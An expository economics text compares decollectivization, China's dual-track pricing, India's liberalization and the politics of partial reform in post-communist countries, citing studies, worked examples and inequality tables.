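The 100,000 workers of a Russian truck factory could not each run a piece of it, but families can each take a field of a collective farm. In China, Vietnam and Albania, nearly all collective farmland passed to families within a few years, mainly because the farms relied on hand labour. In Russia and much of Central Europe, farms depended on machinery, storage and purchased supplies, and most of the land stayed in large farms. Russian workers also received paper shares in the land instead of plots.

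### Output and productivity after reform

Rozelle and Swinnen (2004), in *Success and Failure of Reform*, compared farming in the transition countries of Asia and Europe, and traced the differences in results to prices, land rights and the institutions that help farmers buy and sell. Swinnen (2005), in *Agricultural transformation*, describes three contrasting groups of countries:

| Group average | China, Vietnam | Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary | Russia, Ukraine, Belarus |
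|---|---|---|---|
| Farm workers per hectare before reform | 1.49 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Farming's share of employment before reform | 70% | 13% | 17% |
| How people received land | Plots | Return to former owners | Paper shares |
| Land in individual farms after five years | 99% | 16% | 11% |
| Farm output, first decade | Up more than 50% | Down about 30%, then stable | Down almost 50% |
| Output per farm worker, first decade | Up 25% | Up about 10% a year | Down about 30% |

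Output is a poor measure of how well each country reorganized its farms, because reform moved prices in opposite directions. Communist governments in China and Vietnam had taxed farmers by paying them little, while those in Europe had subsidized farming heavily. Five years into reform, crop prices relative to input prices had risen by 24 percent in the Asian group and fallen by 60 percent in the Russian group. The economists Karen Macours and Johan Swinnen estimated that worse prices caused 40 to 50 percent of the fall in crop output in eight Central and Eastern European countries.

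Output per worker is a better guide, and it rose in Central Europe. Large farms there cut their workforce by an average of 44 percent in five years, while their harvests shrank only somewhat. The farms were not divided, and the people who had to leave could share in the gain only through new jobs, benefits or rent from land they owned.

### What a worker gains and loses by leaving

A family that leaves a collective keeps the full reward for its effort but loses whatever the collective supplied. Swinnen (2009), in *Reforms, Globalization, and Endogenous Agricultural Structures*, identifies two losses. Small farms lose economies of scale, since a combine harvester worth buying for 1,000 hectares is not worth buying for 10. They also suffer from disorganization, because suppliers that served giant farms may have nothing suitable to sell them.

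Suppose 100 workers harvest 200 tonnes of grain together and each receives 2 tonnes. They then divide the land equally, and the extra effort of working for themselves raises output by 30 percent, to 2.6 tonnes each. If losing the shared machine costs 10 percent of that, each worker ends up with 2.34 tonnes, 17 percent more than before. If it costs 50 percent, each ends up with 1.3 tonnes, a loss of 35 percent. In general, dividing the farm raises output when

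(1 + *e*)(1 − *m*) > 1

where *e* is the gain from effort and *m* the share of the harvest lost without the machine. With *e* at 30 percent, the farm can afford to lose up to 23 percent. In practice a farm with a large *m* tends to have a small *e*, because extra effort adds most where people do most of the work by hand.

Even when division would raise output, the members may not choose it. Mathijs and Swinnen (1997), in *The Economics of Agricultural Decollectivization in East Central Europe*, model the decision of a single member, who leaves only if

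EU(income from own farm) − cost of leaving > EU(income from the collective)

Expected utility (EU) is the value a person places on an uncertain income. In the example with the 10 percent loss, suppose disputes over the plot and the cost of buying tools take the equivalent of 0.4 tonnes a year from a worker who leaves. That worker then has 1.94 tonnes and would do better to stay, although the farm as a whole would produce 17 percent more if everyone left.

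Managers can deliberately make leaving more costly. The most productive members have the most to gain by leaving, and their departure lowers the average income of those who stay. In Hungary, members who left after a cooperative had changed its legal form could not take their land or other assets with them, and received only a fraction of the assets' real value in compensation. Bulgaria's reformist government appointed liquidation councils to stop managers from obstructing departures, but the former Communists changed the councils' role and membership when they returned to power.

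### Evidence from between and within countries

Mathijs and Swinnen measured how far each country had broken up its collectives by the share of farmland in individual farms in 1995, adjusted for the share before reform. The index was 94 percent in Albania, 82 in Armenia and 80 in Latvia, but 22 in the Czech Republic, 17 in Hungary and 3 in Slovakia. Across 18 countries, the index was lower where there was more land per worker, which usually meant more machinery, and where more land went back to former owners.

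Their equation accounts for 81 percent of the differences between countries, but that figure overstates how well it explains them, because it uses five variables for only 18 countries. One of the variables applies only to Bulgaria, so the equation automatically fits that country perfectly. Comparisons within a country are stronger evidence because the national laws are the same. In Romania, individual farms held less of the land in counties with more plains, where crops suit large machines (a correlation of −0.71 across 37 counties). In Hungary, 42 percent of the cooperatives in the hilly north broke up, twice the rate in the flatter region of Transdanubia. In Kazakhstan, huge companies grew grain in the north while very small household farms grew cotton in the south.

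Politics could outweigh technology. The Baltic countries associated collective farms with Soviet rule, and their index was on average 54 percentage points higher than the other variables would predict. Latvia gave individual farms the first claim on land and reformed collectives the last.

Macours and Swinnen also compared 15 countries, using one index for the level of development at the start and another for how far central planning had distorted the economy. These starting conditions explained much of the change in output in the first years. Policy mattered too, and output per worker rose more where governments gave people strong use rights and liberalized the rest of the economy.

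Their study also found that the shift to individual farms raised output but lowered average output per worker, which complicates the case for family farming. Output per worker fell because breaking up the farms scattered their equipment, families used labour in place of inputs they could not afford, and people who feared going hungry stayed on the land. In Kyrgyzstan, farm employment rose by 60 percent in five years.

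Total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs combined, gives a more favourable picture. According to Rozelle and Swinnen's figures, it grew by 4 to 9 percent a year in early reform in six countries with labour-intensive farms, including China, Vietnam, Albania and Romania. Individual farms' share of the land in these countries rose from 8 to 84 percent on average. Part of the productivity gain went to supporting extra people on the farm.

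### When suppliers disappear

Under central planning, officials told factories which farms to supply and told farms where to deliver their crops. When planning ended, European farmers had to find their own suppliers and buyers, often without a court to enforce contracts. Macours and Swinnen attribute 30 to 60 percent of the fall in crop output in the eight European countries to such disruptions. *Policy Reform and Agricultural Adjustment in Transition Countries* (Swinnen 2004) reports that fertilizer use fell by 80 percent on average in the transition countries, although the loss of subsidies explains part of that.

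Rozelle and Swinnen (2000) point out in *Transition and Agriculture* that China avoided this problem by leaving its state supply and purchasing system almost unchanged while it divided the land. The channels that had supplied fertilizer to the communes now supplied it to families. In 1985 the government abruptly freed the fertilizer trade, which disrupted supplies so badly that it took back control in 1987. When it tried again five years later, private traders had gained experience and the change caused no disruption.

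Secure land was not enough for farms to do well in Poland. Most Polish farmers had kept their own land under communism, but in the early 1990s they struggled to obtain inputs and sell their crops, and output and productivity did poorly. In Slovakia's sugar industry, output and yields rose dramatically after foreign investors introduced new contracts that secured farmers' supplies.

Albania is the main exception. Its sudden liberalization caused severe disruption, yet farm output grew by almost 10 percent a year from 1991. Collective farming there had left many people hungry, so families divided most of the land by the end of 1992, before parliament passed the laws allowing it. Farms that use few purchased inputs lose little when suppliers disappear, which probably explains why Albania did not need China's gradual approach.

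### Land that went back to former owners

Central European governments mostly returned land to the families who had owned it before collectivization. This mostly kept the large farms together, although many people had expected it to break them up. The former owners or their heirs had usually moved to other work and wanted to rent out the land, and the easiest tenant to find was the farm already using it. A worker who wanted to start a farm had to track down owners scattered across the country, while the managers often knew who the owners were because they had helped run the restitution.

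Dividing ownership therefore did not break up the large farms. In Slovakia, where inheritance had split holdings into especially small pieces, almost all land stayed in large corporate farms. The owners could collect rent, but in some places a single corporate farm dominated the rental market and had little reason to pay well.

### Russia's farmland shares

Russia gave rural people shares in their collective's land without assigning them specific plots. According to Lerman, in *A Decade of Land Reform and Farm Restructuring*, the state's share of farmland fell from 100 percent in 1990 to less than 40 percent in 2000 as people received these rights. On paper, this was one of the largest transfers of land to private owners anywhere. But successors of the collectives, often under the same managers, still farmed about 85 percent of the land.

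A share did not correspond to any particular field. To take possession of a plot, a worker usually had to declare that they intended to start a farm, which managers and local officials often discouraged. Many workers also depended on the large farm for housing and other services.

Even with clear title to their land, most workers would have been short of equipment. The average large farm in 1998 had 6,000 hectares and 193 workers, or about 31 hectares per worker. A family could hardly farm that much without a tractor. By comparison, the average Chinese family in the early 1980s had only half a hectare.

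Some former Soviet countries changed how they distributed land, which helps to separate the effect of paper shares from that of technology. Azerbaijan first handed out shares and then actual plots, after which family farming grew rapidly. This suggests that it mattered whether households received shares or plots. However, Azerbaijani farming used much more labour per hectare than Russian farming, so the same switch might have achieved less in Russia.

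Large Russian farms had little reason to change. Until 1998 the government tolerated their unpaid debts, so they faced no real threat of bankruptcy. Managers still felt obliged to employ everyone in the village, even as output fell.

Lerman argues that Russia should have broken up these farms, on two grounds, neither of them strong. Household plots and other individual farms produced 60 percent of output on less than 15 percent of the land, but the plots used a great deal of labour, and the most successful ones relied on a nearby large farm for inputs and a way to sell their produce. Transition countries with more land in individual use had higher farm growth between 1992 and 1997, but individual land use explains only 14 percent of the differences in growth between countries. A review by Sophia Davidova and Matthew Gorton, which Swinnen cites, found no clear evidence that corporate farms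 are inherently less efficient than family farms.

After 1998 large companies from outside farming began to take over farms. According to Swinnen, workers had often transferred their land shares to their farm in exchange for a job, so an investor who bought the farm when it went bankrupt got the land too. By the mid-2000s one such company, Orel Niva, controlled 337,000 hectares and had 102 large farms, 28 processing plants and 16,000 employees. Lerman had earlier dismissed these takeovers as "a drop in the sea".

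Unlike families, the companies could borrow against assets outside farming, buy fuel directly from the refinery and bargain with regional officials. Their investment may have contributed to the 30 percent growth in Russian crop production between 1998 and 2001. But the land share, like the industrial voucher, had become a way for people other than its original holder to acquire the asset. Countries that handed out plots or returned land to former owners ended up with more equal land ownership.

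### What can be handed out

A government can give people the asset itself if it can be divided into parts that each holder can use alone. Rice land in Vietnam met this condition, as would any AI asset that a household could run without the company that built it. Otherwise people can receive only a claim on an organization that others run. That claim may still be valuable, depending on whether the managers pay and whether the holder can leave with something useful.

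Whether an asset can be divided depends partly on the services available around it. In Romania, separate stations had owned the tractors under communism, which made it easier for members to leave the collectives. Some of the country's most efficient small farmers later formed "family societies", which shared machinery services. In East Germany, small partnerships that pooled some of their production and marketing outperformed every other kind of farm between 1992 and 1997.

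Sharing a machine works only if the price is fair. In the example where losing the machine halves the harvest, a family that could hire it for 15 percent of its crop would keep 2.21 tonnes, more than it had in the collective. But if only one person owned a machine, that person could charge almost half the crop, because the family would have just 1.3 tonnes without it. The family would own its land and control its own work, yet be poorer than it was in the collective. Farmers in northern Kazakhstan had a similar problem selling their grain. Regional officials let favoured large companies export grain but barred smaller producers, often until those producers had paid all their debts for supplies.

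## Can markets be opened without creating losers?

Small grain farmers in northern Kazakhstan would have gained if officials had let them export. But removing most controls hurts whoever benefited from them. A factory that buys coal at a low state price is worse off once that price doubles, even if the country mines more coal as a result. In the 1980s China opened a market but let such buyers keep their old terms. In theory this left nobody worse off, but corrupt officials took a large part of the gain. India lifted its controls, mostly in 1985 and 1991, without guaranteeing anyone the old terms. Its economy grew faster, and people who already had schooling, credit or a good location gained most.

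### Two prices for the same good

Under China's dual-track system, state firms delivered a planned quantity at the planned price and could sell anything beyond it at market prices. Farm quotas worked the same way. Lau, Qian and Roland (2000), in *Reform without Losers*, interpret the system as a way to open markets that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

Suppose steel mills deliver 100 tonnes at a planned price of 1 per tonne. Once they may sell extra steel on the market, they make 20 more tonnes, which cost 1.5 each to make and are worth 2.5 to buyers. At a market price of 2, the mills gain 10 on the extra steel and the buyers gain 10. Factories with a planned allocation still pay 1. If the government had instead freed all prices and steel had gone to 2, those factories would have paid 100 more for the same 100 tonnes.

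The government could also free all prices and make the mills compensate the factories, but it would have to work out how much each factory had lost. Qian (2002) points out in *How Reform Worked in China* that the dual track doesn't require this, because the old plan already lists who gets what.

However, the plan may have sent steel to the wrong factory. If one factory values a tonne at 1.2 and another at 2.5, both gain when the first sells its allocation to the second. The system therefore reaches full efficiency only if recipients may resell planned goods.

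Planned quantities stayed fairly stable while the market grew. The state bought 48 million tons of grain in 1978 and 51 million in 1988, while the harvest grew by 89 million. Planned coal deliveries rose from 329 million tons in 1981 to 427 million in 1989, partly because the state opened new mines, but market sales rose from 293 million to 628 million. The labour market also had two tracks. Existing state employees kept their permanent jobs, while most people the state hired after 1980 got more flexible contracts.

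### Why the state must enforce the plan

A mill that can sell steel on the market for 2 has good reason to deliver less than it owes under the plan at 1. If it delivers only 80 of the 100 tonnes it owes, its planned customers must buy the other 20 on the market and lose 20. Lau, Qian and Roland, in *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization*, therefore require that the original plan be feasible and that the state keep enforcing it. By 1992 the Russian government probably could no longer make its factories deliver, in which case it could not have copied China's reform.

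The state also has to keep the quotas fixed, which China did only in part. Using a survey of 769 state-owned firms, *Corruption during the Economic Transition in China* (Li 2001) found that the firms sold about the same share of their output under the plan in 1989 as in 1981. Because output grew, their compulsory deliveries also grew, by about 4 percent a year, so they kept less of their extra output than the theory assumes.

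Che and Facchini (2004), in *Dual Track Liberalization*, show that people who expect a dual-track reform can shift trade between periods to profit from it, which may undo both the efficiency gain and the protection for losers. For example, a mill that expects free prices next year might hold back steel this year.

### Who took the difference between the prices

In 1989 coal cost 3.6 times as much on the market as under the plan, timber 3 times and steel 1.7 times. An official who controlled planned steel could buy it at the low price and sell it at the high one. Li describes how officials disguised this with "briefcase companies", firms with little more than business cards and a company seal. A supply bureau bought steel at 1,000 yuan a ton and sold it to the first company for 1,050, a permitted 5 percent markup. Each company added the same markup when it sold to the next, and the fifth sold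 the steel at the market price of 1,340. Every sale looked legal, partly because the government had allowed resale to correct the plan's mistakes.

The steel example shows what this does to the buyers:

| Gain or loss | Dual track | All prices freed | Dual track, officials divert 30 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers of the planned 100 tonnes | 0 | −100 | −30 |
| Sellers of the planned 100 tonnes | 0 | +100 | 0 |
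| Buyers of the extra 20 tonnes | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Sellers of the extra 20 tonnes | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Officials | 0 | 0 | +30 |
| Total | +20 | +20 | +20 |

Output figures would not show the diversion, just as with the officials' double plots in the village example. Once officials divert more than 10 tonnes, buyers as a group are worse off than before the reform.

Li estimates that officials diverted 37 percent of planned goods in 1988, up from 17 percent in 1985. The average firm in the survey received a third as much from the plan as it delivered. Li attributed another 30 percent of deliveries to users outside industry, such as households and exporters, and counted the unexplained remainder as diverted. The estimate is rough because the 30 percent comes from a 1997 table of which industries supply which. A separate check on steel alone gives a diversion rate of at least 13 percent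 for 1989.

Chinese economists estimated that the gap between plan and market prices on planned goods totaled 10 to 20 percent of GDP in 1988. If officials diverted about a third of those goods, they and their partners took roughly 3 to 7 percent of GDP that year. Officials also took from people the plan was meant to protect. In Hunan, local officials sold farmers 1,293 tons of subsidized fertilizer at the market price and kept 160,000 yuan.

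The reform did not cause all of this. Even before 1985, officials set higher quotas for goods with low planned prices, which they would have had no reason to do if they were only balancing supply and demand. Li concludes that corruption came from officials' control over planned goods, and that the market made it easier by letting them take cash instead of favours. The buyers' gains were also larger than in the example, at least in coal, where market sales overtook planned deliveries.

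Still, the public blamed the dual-track system, and ending corruption was one of the two main demands of the Tiananmen Square demonstrators in 1989. The government phased out planning, and by the late 1990s it allocated hardly any industrial goods. Bramall argues in *Chinese Transition Paths* that much of China's present inequality of wealth began with these price gaps. The sums were large enough to start fortunes, but the later sales of land, firms and flats to well-placed buyers are better documented as a source of that inequality.

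### India lifts its controls

From 1951 an Indian manufacturer needed a government licence to open a factory, expand it substantially, add a product line or move. The government exempted about a third of industries in 1985 and about half in 1991, when a balance-of-payments crisis and the International Monetary Fund pushed it to reform. It also cut the average tariff on manufactured goods from 133 percent in 1990 to 48 percent in 1997. *Income and Wealth Inequality in India, 1922-2023* (Bharti, Chancel and colleagues, 2024) reports that average annual income growth rose from 1.6 percent between 1960 and 1990 to 3.6 percent between 1990 and 2022, although growth had already picked up in the 1980s.

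Aghion, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization*, studied what the end of licensing did to factories in 16 states between 1980 and 1997. An industry lost its licences everywhere at once, so if it then grew faster in one state than in another, the cause must lie in the states. The four economists suspected labour law. They gave each state a point for every pro-worker change to the main law on industrial disputes, subtracted a point for every pro-employer change, and estimated

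ln(output) = state-industry effect + industry-year effect + state-year effect + *b* · (licensing ended × labour score)

The estimate of *b* was about −0.05, so each extra point in a state's score reduced the output of newly freed industries by about 5 percent compared with the same industries elsewhere. By 1997, manufacturing output in Andhra Pradesh, the most pro-employer state, was about 10 percent higher than it would have been if labour law had made no difference, while in West Bengal, the most pro-worker state, it was 18 percent lower.

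The score is crude because it counts changes to one law and not how officials enforce it. As a result, Kerala, known for its strong unions, is classed as pro-employer. The data also cover only registered factories, which produced about 9 percent of the states' output. More jobs and investment went to pro-employer states, but the study doesn't show whether workers there were paid more.

Ending licensing raised the number of factories by about 6 percent on average. Relative to industries that still needed licences, output rose in nine states and fell in seven, so the average effect on output was about 3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. The method cannot detect a benefit that reached every industry at once, so this small average does not show that the reforms as a whole achieved little.

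### Districts that competed with imports

The tariff cuts hit some places much harder than others. Topalova (2010), in *Factor Immobility and Regional Impacts of Trade Liberalization*, compared districts whose main industries lost a lot of protection with districts whose industries lost little. In rural areas, poverty fell more slowly and consumption grew less in the more exposed districts. These effects were strongest among the poorest people and those least likely to move, and in states where inflexible labour laws kept workers and capital from shifting between industries.

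These results are relative. If poverty falls by 10 points in one district and by 7 in a more exposed one, the estimated effect of the tariff cuts is the 3-point difference. This comparison cannot measure how much of the fall in either district came from liberalization, so the study does not show that trade made India poorer.

The exposed districts fell behind largely because people and capital stayed where they were. In an earlier version, *Trade Liberalization, Poverty, and Inequality* (2007), Topalova describes their mobility as extremely limited and suggests that India may need to redistribute some of the winners' gains. A dual track might not have helped labourers in districts that competed with imports, because it protects existing rights to buy or sell on fixed terms, and they had no such rights.

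### How much went to the top

Bharti and colleagues, who work with the World Inequality Lab in Paris, estimate how India's income was divided before and after the reforms. The last column combines their shares with the growth of average income, which roughly tripled after inflation:

| Group of adults | Share of income, 1990 | Share of income, 2022 | Average income in 2022 as a multiple of 1990 |
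|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest half | 22.4% | 15.0% | 2.1 |
| Middle 40 percent | 44.1% | 27.3% | 1.9 |
| Richest tenth | 33.5% | 57.7% | 5.3 |
| Richest 1 percent (included above) | 10.5% | 22.6% | 6.7 |

Bharti and colleagues revised their latest figure for the richest 1 percent's share up to 23.3 percent when they published the study in 2026. The share was 6 percent in 1982 and began rising before the 1991 reforms.

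On these figures every group gained, and the middle gained least. The poorest half of Indians doubled their income in 32 years, while the poorest half of Chinese increased theirs fivefold in 37. In both countries the poorest half ended with about 15 percent of national income, so the difference came from growth in national income, not from how each country divided that income at the end.

### The dispute over the figures

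India's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, dismissed these estimates as methodologically flawed, according to Outlook Business' *Colonial British Raj Versus Today's Billionaire Raj*. Critics prefer surveys of household spending. Swaminomics' *Fantastically rising inequality?* cites surveys in which the Gini coefficient rose only from 0.30 in 1983 to 0.36 in 2011–12. *The true picture on inequality in India* cites World Bank figures that put the spending Gini lower in 2011–12, at 0.288, and show it falling to 0.255 in 2022–23, compared with 0.62 for income in the World Inequality Database.

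Spending is usually more equal than income, and in India, as in China and Russia, surveys rarely reach the very rich. If a survey misses a tiny group that receives a share *S* of all income, and finds a coefficient of *G* among everyone else, the true coefficient is approximately

*S* + (1 − *S*) · *G*

If *G* is 0.255 and *S*, the estimated share of the richest 1 percent, is 0.226, the adjusted Gini coefficient is 0.42. If *S* is half as large, the coefficient is still 0.34. The surveys therefore cannot show that inequality is low.

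The lab's estimates are also uncertain. Fewer than a tenth of adults file a tax return, so the researchers rely on surveys for nearly everyone else and scale all incomes up by the same factor to match the national accounts. If much of the missing income is company profits, this overstates the incomes of the poor. *Ignorance is Bliss*, from the University of Pennsylvania's CASI, argues that nobody can know the true level of inequality because the government collects no income data, but that even the most credible estimates are too low.

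Survey evidence in The India Forum's *Trends in Economic Inequality in India* suggests that inequality has fallen over the past decade or so. Bharti and colleagues find that the poorest half gained faster than the middle between 2014 and 2022, while the very rich gained fastest. Both findings can be correct if the gap narrowed among the people surveys reach.

The dispute over poverty also stems from missing data. The World Bank reports that poverty has fallen, while articles in Janata Weekly accuse it of presenting a rise as a fall. The government withheld its 2017–18 spending survey, so some researchers used a private one that misses poorer and less educated households, apparently more of them each year, which would make poverty seem to fall faster than it did. Poverty probably hasn't risen since 1990, because the poorest half's income has doubled, but the trend over the past decade is less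 certain.

### What people already had

Access to credit affected which states gained from the end of licensing. Between 1977 and 1990, India's central bank required banks to open four branches in places that had none for every branch they opened in a place that already had one. Aghion and colleagues found that industries freed from licensing grew more in states where this policy had spread banking further.

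Industries that were already productive also pulled ahead. After licensing ended, an industry's output grew about 60 percent more in states that ranked in the top third for its output per worker than in states in the middle third, and about 40 percent less in states in the bottom third. These figures probably exaggerate the advantage, because the economists re-ranked the states each year, and a boom in output would itself raise a state's rank.

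Schooling mattered because much of India's growth came from services, where the best jobs go to educated people. One study that Bharti and colleagues cite attributes a quarter of Indian wage inequality between 1988 and 2018 to unequal education. In 1980, 41 percent of Indian adults could read, compared with 65 percent in China and 84 percent in Vietnam. Nearly 30 percent of Indians were illiterate in 2011, and agriculture still employs about 45 percent of the workforce.

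## Which conditions kept gains and power from concentrating?

Early gains spread most widely where families received similar shares of something they could use on their own, and later gains spread most widely where employers needed more workers. No single condition accounts for who gained in all four countries. India's richest 1 percent doubled their share of income even though the country held competitive elections throughout its reforms. The first gains from China's reform reached most villages, although China held no such elections. The ruling parties in China and Vietnam kept political power even while incomes spread.

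### Eight conditions in four countries

The table compares eight conditions that might have spread the gains with what happened. Each entry is a rough judgement, and a dash means the condition did not apply or comparable evidence is lacking.

| | China to 1985 | China 1990–2010 | Vietnam 1988–93 | Vietnam after 1993 | Russia 1992–96 | Russia after 2000 | India after 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
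| How gains spread | Widely | Unevenly | Widely | Fairly widely | To a few | Unevenly | Unevenly |
| Equal first allocation | Yes | Land only | Mostly | Land only | Vouchers only | No | No |
| Limits on sale | Yes | Land only | Yes | Few | No | No | – |
| Asset a household could use alone | Yes | Land, flats | Yes | Land | Flats only | Flats only | – |
| Checks on officials | Weak | Weak | Some | Some | Weak | Weak | Some |
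| Freedom for new firms to enter | Some | Wide | Some | Wide | Limited | Limited | Wide |
| Demand for labour | Rising | Rising | Rising | Rising | Falling | Recovering | Patchy |
| Public ownership kept | Most | Much | Most | Much | Little | Little | Some |
| Barriers to moving wealth abroad | Strong | Strong | – | – | Weak | Weak | – |

Equal initial shares kept gains from concentrating in China and Vietnam but not in Russia, where vouchers were also distributed equally. Unlike a voucher, a field or a Russian flat was something a family could use without relying on a manager. The Czech Republic is a counterexample, because its factories and large farms stayed whole, yet its richest 1 percent receive about half the share of income that Russia's do.

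Limits on selling vouchers might have helped the Russians who sold theirs for a few dollars. But after Vietnam legalized land sales in 1993, the smallest holdings grew fastest. By then, Vietnamese families had farmed their plots for several years and knew what they were worth, while few Russians could value a voucher.

Vietnam also offers the best evidence that checks on officials help, because families with government jobs received less land than similar neighbours. But China's experience suggests that strong checks aren't required, since its villages divided land fairly evenly with weaker ones. Checks aren't very strong in either country. Trinh (2025), in *The Factional Logic of Political Protection in Authoritarian Regimes*, finds that Chinese officials in the right faction are punished late and leniently, while their Vietnamese counterparts avoid anti-corruption investigations altogether.

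When India stopped requiring licences, new factories opened, but output grew most in states that were already productive. In rural China, income from family businesses was more unequally distributed than income from any other source. Freedom to start a business therefore did not make incomes equal, though Russia's experience suggests that restricting entry is worse. Demand for labour spread income more evenly, since the wages that Chinese villagers earned away from home were distributed more equally than business profits. Even so, rural inequality rose in the 1990s while the number of jobs was growing rapidly.

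China's government kept far more property than Russia's. Novokmet and colleagues report that private owners hold only 30 percent of China's corporate shares, and argue that this limited how far income could concentrate. Batson (2018), in *Privatization, growth and inequality in Russia and China*, notes that "preventing the loss of state assets" entered high-level Chinese policy documents in 2003, and suggests that Chinese leaders would want to avoid Russia's outcome. But public ownership did little to help farmers on the edges of Chinese cities, where the state used its control of land to take most of the increase in land value.

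Barriers to moving wealth abroad are the hardest condition to test. Novokmet and colleagues think China's offshore wealth was probably smaller than Russia's because China controlled capital more tightly, but they have no reliable figure. Such controls also don't stop wealth from concentrating at home, as it did in China once families owned their flats.

Seven columns from four countries are too few to separate the effects of eight conditions. China and Vietnam had almost the same conditions in their first years, so any one of them, or all of them together, could explain why gains spread. The countries also started from different positions. About 70 percent of workers in China and Vietnam farmed, many of them close to hunger, and better incentives could quickly raise what they grew. Russia had far more industry, much of it dependent on subsidies, and no comparable gain that was as easy to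 achieve.

### Evidence from 26 post-communist countries

The former communist countries of Europe and Central Asia allow a larger comparison. Milanovic and Ersado (2010), in *Reform and Inequality during the Transition*, assembled 209 household surveys from 26 of them for 1990 to 2005, and had the other data they needed for 177. They measured reform with scores from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which rates countries from 1 (unreformed) to 4.33 in nine areas. For each tenth of the population, from poorest to richest, they estimated

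income share = country effect + *a* · growth + *b* · inflation + *c* · reform + *d* · government spending + *e* · democracy

The estimates include a country effect, so they depend on how each country changed over time. The next table gives the effect on two of the ten income groups, in percentage points of national income. On average, the poorest tenth received 3.2 percent of income and the richest tenth received 25 percent.

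| Change | Poorest tenth | Richest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One point more reform overall | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| One point more small-scale privatization | +0.4 | −1.1 (uncertain) |
| One point more large-scale privatization | −0.2 (uncertain) | 0.0 (uncertain) |
| One point more infrastructure reform | −0.4 | +1.9 |
| Ten points more democracy (on a 21-point scale) | +0.8 | −3.4 |

Russia's average reform score rose by about one point between the early and late 1990s. By these estimates, a change of that size would cut the poorest tenth's share of national income from 3.2 to 2.5 percent, so national income would have to grow by about 26 percent to keep that group from becoming poorer.

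Selling small state businesses helped the poor, probably because it created jobs. Infrastructure reform hurt the poor because it privatized services such as electricity and water and raised their prices. High inflation also lowered the income shares of the poorer half. Freeing prices and trade made no detectable difference to anyone's share. Neither did total government spending, although Milanovic and Ersado could not separate social spending from the rest.

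They also blame large-scale privatization for inequality, but the effect they estimate is indistinguishable from zero for nine of the ten groups. Flawed survey data may be the reason, since Novokmet and colleagues find that official surveys vastly understate the rise in Russian inequality. An earlier study by Oleksiy Ivaschenko, which covered 24 of these countries up to 1998, did link rising inequality to privatization and the shrinking of industry. Milanovic himself had earlier argued, in *Explaining the increase in inequality during transition* (1999), that inequality rose because the state sector's middle class split, with some people moving into well-paid private jobs and others into unemployment.

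A second weakness is that Milanovic and Ersado assume that foreign lenders and the European Union pressed reform on these countries, so domestic inequality could not have influenced it. That assumption fails if rich and well-connected citizens decided how far the reforms went.

### Winners who stop a reform halfway

Hellman (1998) argues in *Winners Take All* that the early winners from reform in the post-communist countries were a greater obstacle to it than the losers, such as workers who lost their jobs, because the winners profited from the distortions left by partial reform. Economists had expected the losers to block reform.

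Suppose a government lets companies export oil freely but still fixes the domestic price at $10 a tonne, when the world price is $100. A manager who buys 100,000 tonnes at home and sells them abroad makes $9 million. Freeing the domestic price too would make the country richer, but it would wipe out the manager's profit. In general, a group will oppose the next step of a reform when

*s* · *E* < *R*

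where *E* is the step's gain to the whole economy, *s* is the group's share of that gain, and *R* is the income the group would lose. If the step is worth $30 million, managers who expect 5 percent of it will fight to keep their $9 million. A coalition that could expect more than 30 percent would accept the change. Hellman therefore concludes that giving the losers a political voice helps reform, whereas earlier writers had wanted to shield governments from them.

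He grouped the countries by how far they had freed prices, trade and entry into business, leaving out those at war:

| Average for each group | Advanced reformers | Upper middle | Lower middle | Slow reformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | 18% | 43% | 53% | 30% |
| Fall in output, 1989 to 1994 | 19% | 35% | 43% | 28% |

Countries that stopped halfway through reform had the largest increases in inequality and the deepest slumps. In the first half of the 1990s, Russia's average EBRD score for large-scale privatization was 2.0, close to Poland's 2.1, but Russia scored only 1.2 for enterprise restructuring, which includes holding managers accountable, compared with Poland's 2.3. Milanovic and Ersado report that the Gini coefficient rose from 0.26 to 0.41 in Russia by 1994, and from about the same level to 0.32 in Poland by 1995. The EBRD scores suggest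 that the speed of privatization explains less of this contrast than what accompanied it, though they don't record who received the assets or at what price.

Hellman acknowledges that his inequality data cannot establish causation. Reform also went further in countries with more political rights (a correlation of 0.78), but many of these were close to Western Europe, and the prospect of joining the European Union could have encouraged both elections and reform.

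Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, tested Hellman's argument against the older view in 25 former communist countries, judging reforms by inflation and output per person. High unemployment did not endanger reform, and democracies did at least as well as other regimes, which contradicts the older view. Slantchev also inferred from Hellman's argument that short-lived governments would do better, but a government's tenure made no difference in democracies, and longer tenure helped slightly elsewhere. He had no direct measure of the winners' influence, so the study tests the older view more directly than it tests Hellman's argument.

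Other work supports the idea that wider participation can weaken the winners. *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky, 2007) argues that adding a veto player, a person or body whose consent a government needs to change policy, can make reform more likely if all the veto players want change in the same direction and the new one can make proposals. The published version, *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (2010), adds that reversals are less likely when there are several veto players. *Perils of Polarization* instead attributes half-finished reform to former communists and anticommunists blocking each other's plans until policy becomes incoherent. Russia's president and parliament were fighting in this way in 1993, so both explanations may apply there.

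China is harder to explain with Hellman's argument. Officials who resold planned goods had a strong incentive to defend dual-track prices, which were a half-finished reform. Yet the government had phased out nearly all planned allocation by the late 1990s, without elections. China's leaders may have been strong enough to overrule the officials who profited. The officials may also have given up little, since they soon found new opportunities in land and local firms.

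### Russia's oligarchs and the state

Russia in the mid-1990s comes closest to Hellman's description. By his figures, its Gini coefficient doubled in about six years, and the income share of the richest fifth rose by 20 percentage points.

In the 1996 election, the bankers were mainly protecting what they had already gained. They financed President Yeltsin's campaign, and Berezovsky and the media owner Vladimir Gusinsky supported him on the television channels they controlled. Yeltsin won and made Potanin a deputy prime minister. The number of votes the bankers' help won him is unknown. Their conduct fits Hellman's view that the winners from a reform want neither to reverse it nor to finish it. But he expected competitive elections to restrain the winners, and this one made the president depend on them.

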